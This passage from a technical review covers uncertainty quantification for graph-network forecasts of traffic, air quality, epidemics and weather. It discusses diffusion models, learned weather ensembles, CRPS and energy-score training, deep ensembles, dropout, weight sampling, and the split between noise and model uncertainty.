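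Wen and colleagues tested DiffSTG on traffic flow at 170 Californian sensors and on air pollution in Beijing and Guangzhou. They report a CRPS 4% to 14% lower than that of the best competing probabilistic method. These percentages come from scores rounded to two decimals, so the 14% gain, from 0.07 to 0.06, could have been anything from almost nothing to 27% before rounding. When they averaged DiffSTG's scenarios into a point forecast, it was less accurate than the forecasts of the best deterministic graph models.

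DiffSTG's improvement in speed was clearer. TimeGrad, an earlier diffusion model, forecasts one time step at a time and runs the whole denoising process for each. TimeGrad took 672 seconds to draw 32 scenarios for Guangzhou, while DiffSTG took 0.95 seconds, or 0.21 with shortcuts.

The scores again treat each node separately. Wen and colleagues present the similar predicted distributions of two nearby stations as evidence that the model learned spatial dependence. But two stations can have identical distributions and still vary independently, like the ten links. Weather forecasters have tested joint forecasts much more thoroughly.

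### Why squared error blurs the weather

In weather models, the nodes are points on a global grid, and the model forecasts six or twelve hours at a time, using each forecast as input for the next. GraphCast, a GNN from Google DeepMind, showed that this approach can rival physics-based forecasts. Its training minimizes squared error, so its forecasts approach the mean of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a model knows the shape of a pressure wave of wavelength $\lambda$ exactly, but its position has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $d$. Averaging over all possible positions multiplies the wave's height by

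$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right)^2\right)$$

If $d$ is 100 km, a wave 1,000 km long keeps 82% of its height. If $d$ grows to 300 km later in the forecast, the same wave keeps only 17%, while a wave 4,000 km long still keeps 90%. Small features therefore fade much sooner than large ones, which looks like blurring on a map.

The atmosphere would never look like the blurred map, just as the sensor with occasional jams never records its mean speed. Averaging can even remove strong winds from the forecast. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 20 m/s from the north or the south, the mean wind is zero.

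A realistic scenario has a larger average error than the blurred mean forecast. If the forecast distribution is right, the scenario and the real outcome are two independent draws from it. Their squared difference is on average twice the variance, so the scenario's root-mean-square error is 41% larger than the mean's. Blurry models therefore do well in tables of average error. For this reason, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) checks how much variation a forecast has at each wavelength.

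### Learned ensembles against the physics-based one

Meteorologists have long dealt with this by running an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics-based model about 50 times from slightly different starting states, with random changes to its physics. Learned models are usually judged against this ensemble. Graph-EFM (2024), an early learned alternative, is a variational autoencoder, which turns random draws of hidden variables into forecasts.

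Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first learned model to clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It's a diffusion model like DiffSTG, but it generates one 12-hour step at a time from the previous two states. Alet and colleagues compared GenCast with the ensemble for 2023 and found that it had a better CRPS on 96.5% of targets (combinations of weather variable, height and lead time), by 4.7% on average. ECMWF moved its ensemble to a finer grid in the middle of that year, and GenCast still scored better on 95% of targets afterwards.

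Alet and colleagues then proposed the Functional Generative Network (FGN), which Google made into a product, *WeatherNext 2* (2025). FGN needs one pass through the network per step, whereas GenCast denoises each step repeatedly. For each scenario and step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network, where they rescale the internal values in the same way at every location. This is like changing the network's weights slightly each time. FGN also combines four separately trained models.

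In training, FGN makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of every value $y$. Its loss is an estimate of the CRPS:

$$\tfrac12\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\right)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

This is zero if $y$ lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance from $y$ to the nearer one. The network can't keep this low by spreading its forecasts very widely, because it draws the two independently, and both would often land far from $y$ on the same side.

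FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, with an average improvement of 6.5%. Its average improvement over the physics-based ensemble was more than 10%. FGN produces a 15-day scenario in just under a minute on one chip, eight times as fast as GenCast.

If an ensemble is calibrated, the real outcome behaves like one more member, so the typical spread of the members should match the typical error of their mean. FGN's ratio of spread to error was close to 1 at all lead times, and GenCast's was slightly worse in the first five to seven days. Like average coverage, this ratio can look good even when the ensemble is too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

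*Extremes.* Alet and colleagues also measured how much money the forecasts would save someone who can pay to prepare for an extreme event, such as the road manager salting the roads. FGN matched GenCast for temperatures above the 99.99th percentile for the place and season, and did better for winds. They used 56 scenarios, which limits what a user can learn about unlikely events. An event with a 1% probability would be missing from all 56 more than half the time.

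FGN's average predicted track for tropical cyclones was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. Part of the gain came from FGN's shorter time steps, which make it easier for software to follow a storm, but FGN was still more accurate than GenCast beyond two days when Alet and colleagues used 12-hour steps. In *Nature*, Google DeepMind (2026) reported a similar one-day gain for a WeatherNext model that predicts a cyclone's intensity and wind structure as well as its track.

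*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents Astra, a newer model that has comparable skill to GenCast but took about a tenth as much compute to train. It beat ECMWF's ensemble on 98% of 570 targets. On one consumer graphics card, it can produce fifty 15-day scenarios in 34 minutes.

### Can separate scores teach joint structure?

FGN's loss compares one value at a time, at one location and height, so it can't distinguish right correlations from wrong ones. In the route example, a forecast with independent delays and one with correlations of 0.5 have the same CRPS on each link and differ only in their CRPS for the trip total. If the true correlation is 0.5, the CRPS for the total averages 4.18 minutes for the correct forecast and 4.65 for the one that assumes independence.

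*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) uses randomly shifted sine waves to demonstrate the problem. At any one point, the possible values have the same distribution whatever the wavelength, so the CRPS, calculated at each point separately, was the same for forecasts with the right wavelength and the wrong one.

Yet FGN did learn joint structure. Alet and colleagues averaged its forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across and scored the averages, which, like a trip total, depend on how values at different places vary together. FGN's CRPS on these averages was 8.7% better than GenCast's, although GenCast trains on the joint distribution directly. FGN was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which depends on two wind components that FGN forecasts separately.

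Multi-step training might explain some of this, because a state with unrealistic patterns leads to worse forecasts at the next step. A simpler version of FGN is therefore a better test. It used a single model of GenCast's size, took 12-hour steps and was trained only on single steps, and it still matched or beat GenCast on 91% of targets and generally did better on area averages.

Alet and colleagues suggest that the explanation is how few random numbers the network uses. All the random variation in a single step's 87 million output values comes from the same 32 numbers, so the network can't vary each location independently. The easiest way to get the spread right everywhere may then be to learn patterns that really occur. They present this as speculation, and nothing guarantees that the network will learn such patterns. Too few random numbers can also make correlations too strong. If one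 number drove the delays on all ten links in the same direction, the trip's standard deviation would be 10 minutes instead of 7.4. FGN's forecasts sometimes contain faint honeycomb patterns, which may be a result of this problem.

ECMWF's experience supports the idea that noise design matters. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a model with a similar loss that beat the physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times in the medium range. But its noise differs from place to place, and its forecasts had too much small-scale variation. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel reduced this variation with a loss that splits each map into a smooth part and the remaining detail, and computes the CRPS for both. The accuracy scores barely changed, so the problem and the improvement could not have been detected from those scores alone.

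The energy score is a direct way to train on several nodes at once. It replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between vectors. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained three versions of ECMWF's model on a coarse grid. One used the CRPS, one used an energy score for the whole globe, and one used energy scores for each node and its neighbours in a graph. The neighbourhood version also needs a small global term, because scores for small groups of nodes can't detect wrong correlations between distant nodes. The three versions had broadly similar skill, though in the tropics the neighbourhood version did somewhat better than the CRPS version and the global version did somewhat worse.

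Training on separate scores can work, then, if the network's design forces nodes to vary together. Sums and differences across nodes still need testing, since the training loss does not reflect errors in them.

### In daily use

ECMWF put its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics-based one. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models for measures such as surface temperature, though at a lower resolution. The current version, documented in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, has run since 12 May 2026. Four times a day, it produces 51 scenarios for the next 15 days on a grid of about 31 km. A GNN moves the data from the weather grid to an internal grid and back, and a transformer processes it in between. ECMWF trained this version with the loss that separates smooth patterns from detail. With the same upgrade, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast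 and other outside models as experiments.

AIFS ENS is over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to ECMWF. It still depends on that system for its starting state, which combines observations with a physics-based forecast. In 2026, ECMWF changed how it computes the starting state, which raised errors in temperature near the ground by up to 20% in the old version of AIFS, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Further training on data from the new system removed the problem almost everywhere except in the Arctic.

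Google released WeatherNext 3 in August 2026. It takes in live satellite images, starts a new forecast every hour and also trains on weather-station readings. Google reports a CRPS for precipitation up to 50% lower than that of physics-based forecasts. ECMWF has begun testing an ensemble that forecasts six weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), it matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble in weeks two to six.

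### What carries over to roads and disease

Weather models have far more data. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on about 39 years of global weather before adjusting it to recent data. Each atmospheric state in that record has 87 million values, about twelve times as many as the whole METR-LA traffic dataset.

The difference matters most for extremes. At any lead time, a year of global forecasts contains roughly 150,000 grid values above the 99.99th percentile, although many belong to the same storms. The test period of METR-LA has about 140 readings that extreme, and they could all come from a few jams. Even for weather, ECMWF found one year too short for testing its six-week forecasts, because some important events occur only a few times a year, so it kept five years out of training. Few traffic datasets are that long, and five years of disease records may contain only a few large outbreaks.

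The laws of physics are also the same everywhere, so a weather model can apply what it learns over one ocean to another. But a junction with an unusual layout has its own traffic patterns, and a disease spreads differently once people change their behaviour. A large generative model might therefore do less well on these problems than its success with weather suggests.

The scoring methods are easy to apply elsewhere. Anyone with forecast scenarios can calculate the CRPS for trip times on real routes, or for the total number of patients in a region, with almost no extra computation. The energy score for graph neighbourhoods requires only a graph with weighted edges, so it could work on a sensor network. FGN's shared noise would be simple to add to a traffic model, but the right number of random values for 207 sensors may be very different from FGN's 32.

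When data is scarce, reusing past errors is a sensible baseline. For each past morning that the model didn't train on, the analyst adds the full set of residuals, across all sensors and time steps, to today's forecast. Each morning gives one scenario that preserves the correlations between that day's errors, so there is no need to estimate a covariance matrix. METR-LA's tuning period has only about twelve such mornings, too few for a 95% interval, and the method assumes that errors are correlated today as they were then. A diffusion model for traffic should at least beat this baseline on trip times before anyone relies on its scenarios.

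## Estimating doubt about the model

Many sets of weights would fit a network's training data about equally well, but training produces only one. If the others would all forecast about 54 mph for a sensor at 9:00, the choice hardly matters, but if their forecasts range from 45 to 63 mph, the training data don't determine the answer and the forecast deserves less trust. The spread of forecasts across plausible models is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It could also help with unfamiliar inputs, where a single network's predicted variance is unreliable, because networks that give similar forecasts for ordinary traffic are less likely to do so for a snowstorm.

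### Adding noise and disagreement

Suppose $M$ models each forecast a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the same sensor and time, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The total variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m-\bar\mu\right)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The noise term represents aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement term represents epistemic uncertainty, although researchers dispute how well the terms measure either. The terms add up because an outcome can differ from the combined forecast both when the models are wrong about the mean and when the outcome varies around it.

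If three models predict 50, 54 and 58 mph with variances of 9, 16 and 11, the combined forecast is 54 mph. Noise contributes $(9+16+11)/3 = 12$ and disagreement between the models contributes $(16+0+16)/2 = 16$, for a total variance of 28. The standard deviation is 5.3 mph, and the 95% interval, assuming a normal distribution, is 43.6 to 64.4 mph.

Some authors divide the second sum by $M$, which gives 10.7 instead of 16. Dividing by $M$ treats the three models as the only candidates, while dividing by $M-1$ treats them as a sample from many. With 25 models, the two results differ by only 4%.

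Three models are too few to measure disagreement well. If plausible forecasts follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of three of them could be a sixth of the true value or nearly twice as large. With 25 models, it will usually be within about 28% of the true value. Adding models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement.

An interval also needs both terms. Suppose a model only has to learn a sensor's average speed at 8:00, and readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 mph. The estimated average has a standard error of $6/\sqrt9 = 2$ mph after 9 mornings and 0.2 mph after 900. The readings' standard deviation is still 6 mph, so after 900 mornings a 95% interval based only on doubt about the average would be 0.8 mph wide and contain about 5% of readings.

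### Where the models come from

In Bayesian statistics, a modeller starts with a prior distribution $p(w)$ over the weights $w$ and updates it with the data $D$:

$$p(w\mid D) \propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$$

The result, called the posterior, gives high probability to weights that fit the data well and are plausible under the prior. The ideal forecast would average over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a network with many thousands of weights, so practical methods use a limited number of models.

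Of these methods, Monte Carlo dropout, or dropout at prediction time, takes the least computation. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, then leaves them all on. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off when the network makes forecasts, so each pass uses a slightly different network and the passes together act as an ensemble. In their 2021 benchmark, Wu and colleagues used a 5% dropout rate and 50 passes. This requires only one training run, but every forecast takes 50 times as much computation as a single pass.

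The spread depends on the dropout rate, which the modeller picks. Suppose a forecast of 60 mph is the sum of ten contributions of 6 mph, and each pass drops each contribution with 5% probability and scales up the rest to keep the average forecast at 60 mph. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of 4.4 mph. Raising the rate to 10% increases the standard deviation to 6.3 mph, although the data haven't changed. *UQ-SHRED* (2026), a paper on reconstructing a system's state from few sensors, notes that dropout lacks a formal guarantee that its predictive distribution converges to the right one.

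Weight sampling tries to draw weights from the posterior itself. Ordinary training moves the weights downhill on the loss until they settle. Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) adds random noise to each step, so that the weights keep wandering and spend more time in regions with a higher posterior probability. Wu and colleagues used a version with three updates per step:

$$\begin{aligned}w' &= w + h\,v\\ v' &= (1-h\,\xi)\,v - h\,\nabla\tilde L(w) + \varepsilon\\ \xi' &= \xi + h\left(\|v\|^2/d - 1\right)\end{aligned}$$

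Primes mark the new values. The weights $w$ behave like the position of a ball on a hilly surface, with momentum $v$ and friction $\xi$. The slope of the loss, $\nabla\tilde L$, pulls the ball downhill, while random kicks $\varepsilon$ keep it moving. The kicks are normally distributed with variance $2Ah$, where $h$ is the step size and $A$ is a constant that the modeller picks. The last line increases the friction when the squared momentum, averaged over the $d$ weights, exceeds 1, and reduces it when the average is below 1. Adjusting the friction is useful because each step estimates the slope from a small batch of data, which adds noise of unknown size.

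Wu and colleagues ran such chains in parallel and used 25 sampled networks, which took about 25 times as much computation as training one. In theory, the samples follow the posterior once the chains have converged. But the researchers stopped the chains after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) because this improved results on the test set, so the samples may not represent the posterior well.

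Bootstrap retraining changes the training data instead. The textbook bootstrap resamples the training set with replacement, but Wu and colleagues left out a random half of it, retrained the network, and repeated this 25 times. If the forecasts depend heavily on which half the network was trained on, the data don't determine them well. A drawback is that every network is trained on only half of the data.

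A deep ensemble, proposed by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, is a set of several networks with the same architecture, each trained on all the data but started from different random weights. Each network usually outputs a mean and a variance, so the variance formula applies directly.

| Method | What differs between models | Training runs | Passes per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Units switched off | 1 | 50 |
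| Weight sampling | Random kicks during training | 25 | 25 |
| Bootstrap | Half of the training data | 25 | 25 |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights | One per model | One per model |

The numbers for the first three methods come from Wu and colleagues. Quantile training and interval-score training need one run and one pass for each nominal level, while the sampling methods can produce intervals at every level from the same set of models.

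### The benchmark of 2021

Wu and colleagues compared their methods on three problems, including traffic and air quality. They forecast traffic on the METR-LA dataset with DCRNN, a graph network. They forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing up to 48 hours ahead with a convolutional network instead, because that data lay on a regular grid.

The third problem was forecasting COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states up to four weeks ahead, using records from late May to mid-September 2020. The edge weights were the average daily numbers of air passengers between states. Sixteen weeks of data were too few for DCRNN to learn the course of an epidemic, so it learned corrections to the forecasts of GLEAM, an epidemic simulation. A network that Wu and colleagues trained on deaths alone had a root-mean-square error of 162 to 240 deaths, depending on how far ahead it forecast, compared with 58 to 71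 for the corrected simulation. But at four weeks ahead, the corrections did not improve GLEAM's forecasts.

The table gives the MAE and the interval score at the 95% level. Traffic is forecast 60 minutes ahead, air quality over the full 48 hours, and deaths four weeks ahead. The last row is an ensemble that Mallick and colleagues published the following year.

| Method | Traffic: MAE | Traffic: score | Air: MAE | Air: score | Deaths: MAE | Deaths: score |
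|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile training | 3.19 | 25.74 | 27.8 | 189 | 46.2 | 455 |
| Interval-score training | 3.65 | 24.33 | 30.2 | 180 | 44.5 | 429 |
| Dropout | 3.70 | 43.11 | 26.0 | 881 | 42.3 | 891 |
| Bootstrap | 3.99 | 38.58 | 25.7 | 531 | 41.7 | 1,035 |
| Weight sampling | 3.00 | 30.35 | 24.7 | 315 | 40.7 | 852 |
| Tuned ensemble (2022) | 2.83 | 29.33 | – | – | – | – |

Among the 2021 methods, weight sampling gave the most accurate central forecasts on all three problems. It beat the same networks trained only for point forecasts, which had errors of 3.14, 26.8 and 42.4. Interval-score training gave the best intervals on all three, and quantile training's were nearly as good.

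The sampling methods' intervals did badly largely because they left out the noise, as in the example with 900 mornings. Wu and colleagues built the bootstrap intervals from the forecasts of the retrained networks, and they describe the weight-sampling intervals as quantiles over sampled networks. They simplified the dropout method to include only model uncertainty. For air quality, the dropout intervals averaged 9 µg/m³ in width, or less than 5 µg/m³ to either side, while the forecasts were off by an average of 26 µg/m³, so the intervals couldn't be expected to contain many outcomes.

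More samples wouldn't solve this. The scores for bootstrap and weight sampling did improve as the number of samples grew, and Wu and colleagues recommend both methods to users with plenty of data and computing power. But more samples only bring the interval closer to the true spread of the models' forecasts, which still excludes the noise. (With 25 models there is a smaller problem too. Even the range from the lowest forecast to the highest would contain a 26th model's forecast only 92% of the time.)

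On METR-LA, the dropout intervals scored badly even though they were about as wide on average as those from quantile training (14.46 mph versus 14.50 mph). Outcomes fell outside the dropout intervals by an average of 0.72 mph, compared with 0.28 mph for quantile training, counting covered outcomes as zero. The dropout intervals must therefore have been too narrow when wider ones were needed, or centred on worse forecasts, or both.

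### An ensemble of 25 tuned networks

Mallick and colleagues accounted for the missing noise by training each DCRNN in their ensemble to predict quantiles, using simultaneous quantile regression. They also varied the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers.

Mallick and colleagues ran a search program for 12 hours, with 100 training jobs at a time, and evaluated 453 configurations. They fitted a Gaussian copula, a model of how the good settings vary together, to the best 10%. They then drew 100 new configurations from the copula, trained a network with each, and kept the 25 networks with the lowest loss on the tuning data. The ensemble's forecast is the average of the 25 networks' medians.

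At the 60-minute horizon, this ensemble had the most accurate point forecasts, with an error of 2.83 mph. Its interval score of 29.33 was only slightly better than weight sampling's 30.35 and clearly worse than the best score, 24.33, which came from interval-score training. A traffic agency could combine the ensemble's point forecasts with the intervals from interval-score training, but it would have to check that each forecast falls inside its interval.

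Surprisingly, an ensemble of 25 networks with quantile outputs had worse intervals than a single network trained on quantiles, which scored 25.74. The ensemble's intervals were narrower, at 12.3 mph. One possible reason for the worse result is that each network in the ensemble had to learn all quantile levels, whereas Wu and colleagues trained theirs on just the three they needed. The way the ensemble combines its bounds may also contribute. In the paper's plots, the 95% interval runs from the median of the 25 lower bounds to the median of the 25 upper bounds, which leaves out most of the disagreement between the networks. If the scored intervals use the same bounds, they reflect the noise but little of the doubt about the model.

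The comparison was also uneven. Mallick and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from Wu and colleagues, who had used the standard DCRNN settings, while the ensemble came from a search of 453 configurations followed by another 100 training runs. The size of the search mattered a great deal. The median test loss of the 25 selected networks was 3.96 when the search ran 10 jobs at a time and 2.80 when it ran 100. The results table omits the best single network from the search, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from combining networks and how much from tuning them.

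There is also an error in the variance formula. To get a standard deviation from each network's quantiles, Mallick and colleagues use

$$\frac{q_{66\%}-q_{33\%}}{2}$$

and state that this equals $\sigma$ for a normal distribution. It is actually about $0.43\sigma$. Half the gap between the 16% and 84% quantiles would be almost exactly right. Because the formula squares this number, it understates the noise variance by a factor of about 5.5. In the three-model example, the noise term would be 2.2 instead of 12, and noise would appear to make up 12% of the total variance instead of 43%.

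The error shouldn't affect the interval scores, which the paper defines using the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, but it undermines comparisons between noise and disagreement. The paper's practical advice relies on the disagreement term alone, so the error doesn't affect it. At the 11 sensors with the most variable speeds, the networks' forecasts for the next hour differed so much that Mallick and colleagues recommend forecasting only 15 minutes ahead. For the next 42 most variable sensors, they recommend 30 minutes.

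*Uncertainty Quantification for Traffic Forecasting Using Deep-Ensemble-Based Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Mallick, Macfarlane and Balaprakash, 2024), the journal version, keeps the same four stages: quantile training, search, copula and decomposition. The code is public, and anyone who reuses the decomposition should check which quantiles it uses before relying on the noise term.

### DeepSTUQ: noise, dropout and averaged weights

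A direct test of how much each term contributes came from Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Traffic Forecasting*. Their method, DeepSTUQ, starts with a graph network that learns its own edges, and gives it separate outputs for the mean and the variance. The training loss is

$$L = \lambda\left(\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + (1-\lambda)\,|y-\mu|$$

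plus a penalty on large weights. The first part is twice the usual normal loss, without its constant. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the absolute error has most of the weight, which helps training converge. Dropout is active throughout, in both the graph layers and the output layers.

The next stage imitates an ensemble without storing one. Training continues for 20 more epochs, in pairs. In the first epoch of each pair, the learning rate starts high, which pushes the weights away from their current solution, and then falls. In the second, it stays low while the weights settle. At the end of the pair, the method adds the new weights to a running average:

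$$w_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,w_{\text{avg}} + w}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of sets already in the average. The result is one network whose weights are the average of ten sets. This saves memory and time, but a single network can't disagree with itself, so all of the disagreement in DeepSTUQ's intervals comes from dropout. Finally, the method rescales the predicted noise on held-out data and makes each forecast with ten dropout passes.

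Qian and colleagues tested this by forecasting vehicle counts up to an hour ahead at four sets of Californian sensors. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals and their mean width in vehicles per five minutes. The fast ensemble consists of ten networks saved during a single training run as the learning rate rose and fell.

| Intervals based on | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
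| Dropout only | 44%, 20 | 34%, 17 | 54%, 31 | 50%, 24 |
| Fast ensemble only | 31%, 13 | 43%, 22 | 38%, 19 | 50%, 24 |
| Noise output only | 92%, 74 | 93%, 103 | 94%, 113 | 95%, 93 |
| Noise output and dropout | 94%, 73 | 95%, 108 | 96%, 112 | 96%, 91 |
| DeepSTUQ | 95%, 77 | 95%, 105 | 96%, 112 | 96%, 90 |

The 95% intervals missed about half of the outcomes or more when the model had no noise output. Adding one brought coverage close to 95%, even before including any doubt about the model. Judging by the interval widths, disagreement among the dropout predictions makes up only about 3% to 8% of the total variance. Since variances add, including it should widen an interval by a few percent.

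Adding dropout to the noise output still improved coverage on all four datasets. On three of them the intervals also became slightly narrower, so the improvement there must come mostly from better-centred intervals. Averaging over dropout passes cut the mean absolute error on PEMS03 from 15.97 to 15.29 vehicles, and averaging the weights cut it further, to 15.13. On PEMS07, averaging the weights made practically no difference.

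In the journal version, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Uncertainty Quantification in Traffic Flow Forecasting*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concede that the normal distribution may not fit real traffic and that the original intervals could cover too few outcomes at longer horizons. They replace the single rescaling factor with a separate conformal correction for each horizon, and they can update these corrections as new data arrive. Average coverage was between 95.0% and 95.4% on all four datasets, and the intervals were narrower than before on three of them.

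DeepSTUQ is still a common baseline. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) compares it and other baselines with a new method that also uses dropout, with 30 passes per forecast.

### Ensembles that barely disagree

There are two possible explanations for so little disagreement. The first is that the networks have enough data to estimate the mean well. *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states* (2024) supports this for short-term traffic forecasts. It found that randomness in the traffic itself is the main limit on accuracy, since the same conditions can lead to either a jam or free flow. More speed and flow data would therefore help little, though other types of data might help more.

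The networks may instead agree because they all make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is misleading. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports evidence of this on eight graph datasets and calls it epistemic collapse.

One of their tests was to estimate road speeds at unmeasured places in California, not to forecast future speeds. They scored each method by its negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, and its root-mean-square error (RMSE).

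| Method | Negative log-likelihood | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Same normal distribution everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Graph Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble's point estimates were better than the constant distribution's, but the ensemble was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. The Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights, did slightly better than the constant distribution. A graph Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby nodes have similar values, was more uncertain farther from the places where speed was measured. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at those places.

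This is a hard case for graph networks because the nodes had no informative features besides the known speeds. On the other datasets, ensembles beat a constant guess but had only a small advantage over a single network. In computer vision, an ensemble typically gives the true outcome about 20% more likelihood than a single network does. Vieira and colleagues measured gains of less than 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a maximum of 14%. Ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five.

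To find the source of the gains, they also combined the ensemble's average forecast with the variance of one randomly chosen member. On two of three regression datasets, this scored almost as well as the full ensemble, so the benefit came from a more accurate centre of the forecast distribution. The dropout results of Qian and colleagues fit this finding, as do the accurate centres that weight sampling and the tuned ensemble produced on METR-LA. *GraphPPD* (2025) also found that ensembles often classified graphs considerably better than single networks, though they needed a lot of computation, while dropout didn't help.

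Vieira and colleagues suggest that message passing causes the collapse. It makes neighbouring nodes' predictions similar, which leaves little room for networks to differ between nodes with known values. Suppose three places lie in a row, the outer two have known speeds of 50 and 60 mph, and every network fits both exactly. Each network then differs only in its prediction $b$ for the middle. A measure of roughness is the sum of squared differences along the edges, which here is

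$$(b-50)^2 + (60-b)^2 = 50 + 2(b-55)^2$$

If message passing keeps the average roughness at or below 58, then the average of $(b-55)^2$ can't exceed 4, and the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of at most 2 mph. The general theorem has the same form. When all networks fit the known values exactly,

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

where $V_{\text{epi}}$ is the disagreement summed over all nodes, $\rho$ is the limit on average roughness, and $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the least roughness that fits the known values. The number $\lambda_U$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the known ones, which allows more disagreement. In the example, $\rho = 58$, $\mathcal E_{\min} = 50$ and $\lambda_U = 2$.

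The theorem doesn't carry over directly to forecasting. It relies on known values at some nodes to keep the networks' predictions similar, but in an hour-ahead forecast for 9:00, no node's 9:00 value is known yet. It also can't explain why the Bayesian network did better than the ensemble, as Vieira and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, it concerns networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and predictions could vary more in an ensemble with varied hyperparameters, like that of Mallick and colleagues.

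*Practical Non-Stationary Graph Gaussian Processes* (2026) also found standard ensembles weak. An ensemble of graph networks with mean and variance outputs had a worse likelihood than the best graph Gaussian process on all five datasets, by margins that ranged from small to very large. On METR-LA, the Gaussian process also had an RMSE about 10% lower, though this is in scaled units and can't be compared with the hour-ahead errors above. Results were more mixed for Californian weather, where the ensemble beat the simplest Gaussian process in seven of twelve months.

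These studies weaken the case for deep ensembles, but they don't establish how the methods rank for hour-ahead traffic forecasts. That would require rerunning the 2021 benchmark with a noise output and the same tuning budget for every method. Until then, the sensible approach that needs the least compute is to add a noise or quantile output first, then test whether using several networks improves the central forecast enough to justify the extra compute. Vieira and colleagues suggest training several networks and keeping only the one that does best on held-out data, which needs even less compute.

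The evidence so far suggests that ensembles are poor at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Vieira and colleagues tested them on two datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs. Errors grew, but the networks' predictions remained largely similar, and the ensemble's gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. An agency that relies on differences between its models' predictions to detect unreliable forecasts may therefore get no warning when a road layout changes.

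## Separating noise in the data from ignorance of the model

Suppose a model's speed forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 mph both at a busy on-ramp, where jams form without warning, and at a junction that opened last week. The prediction intervals are equally wide but call for different responses. At the on-ramp, the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise in the data, so a driver with an appointment needs a safety margin. At the new junction, it is mostly epistemic, meaning it comes from the model having too little data to learn from, so the agency should collect more and perhaps withhold the forecast until then.

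The total variance is the same in both cases, so it can't guide this choice. Ensembles, dropout and several newer methods produce separate numbers for noise and ignorance, but it is much less certain that the numbers measure these two things.

### Where uncertainty enters a graph model

*A General Framework for quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic uncertainty* (Munikoti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) classifies errors in the node readings and uncertainty about the edges as aleatoric, and uncertainty about the learned weights as epistemic. The survey by Wang and colleagues adds three epistemic sources: the choice of architecture, training settings such as the learning rate, and differences between the training data and the data the model is used on.

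On a road network, a detector can misread or fail, and a road can close, so its edge no longer carries traffic. Nodes can also be missing. If an on-ramp has no detector, the cars that join there show up only as an unexplained drop in speed at the next sensor.

Some of these sources are hard to classify. Road closures look like noise in the data if nobody records them, but if the agency keeps a log of closures and hasn't connected it to the model, the uncertainty they cause is closer to ignorance.

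Message passing can reduce errors in the readings. Suppose a node averages the readings of four neighbours, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 mph. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of 2 mph. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because rain affects all the detectors, the standard deviation of the average's error is 3.2 mph, and adding more neighbours cannot bring it below 2.8 mph.

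Message passing can also spread a fault. Suppose sensors lie in a row along a road where traffic moves at 60 mph, and one is stuck at zero. In each round, every sensor's new value is half its old value plus half the average of its two neighbours' values. After one round, the sensors next to the faulty one are 15 mph too low. After two rounds, the sensors two places away are 3.75 mph too low. A network can learn to ignore a stuck zero if it sees enough examples, but a zero can also mean that traffic has stopped.

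### Propagating input noise layer by layer

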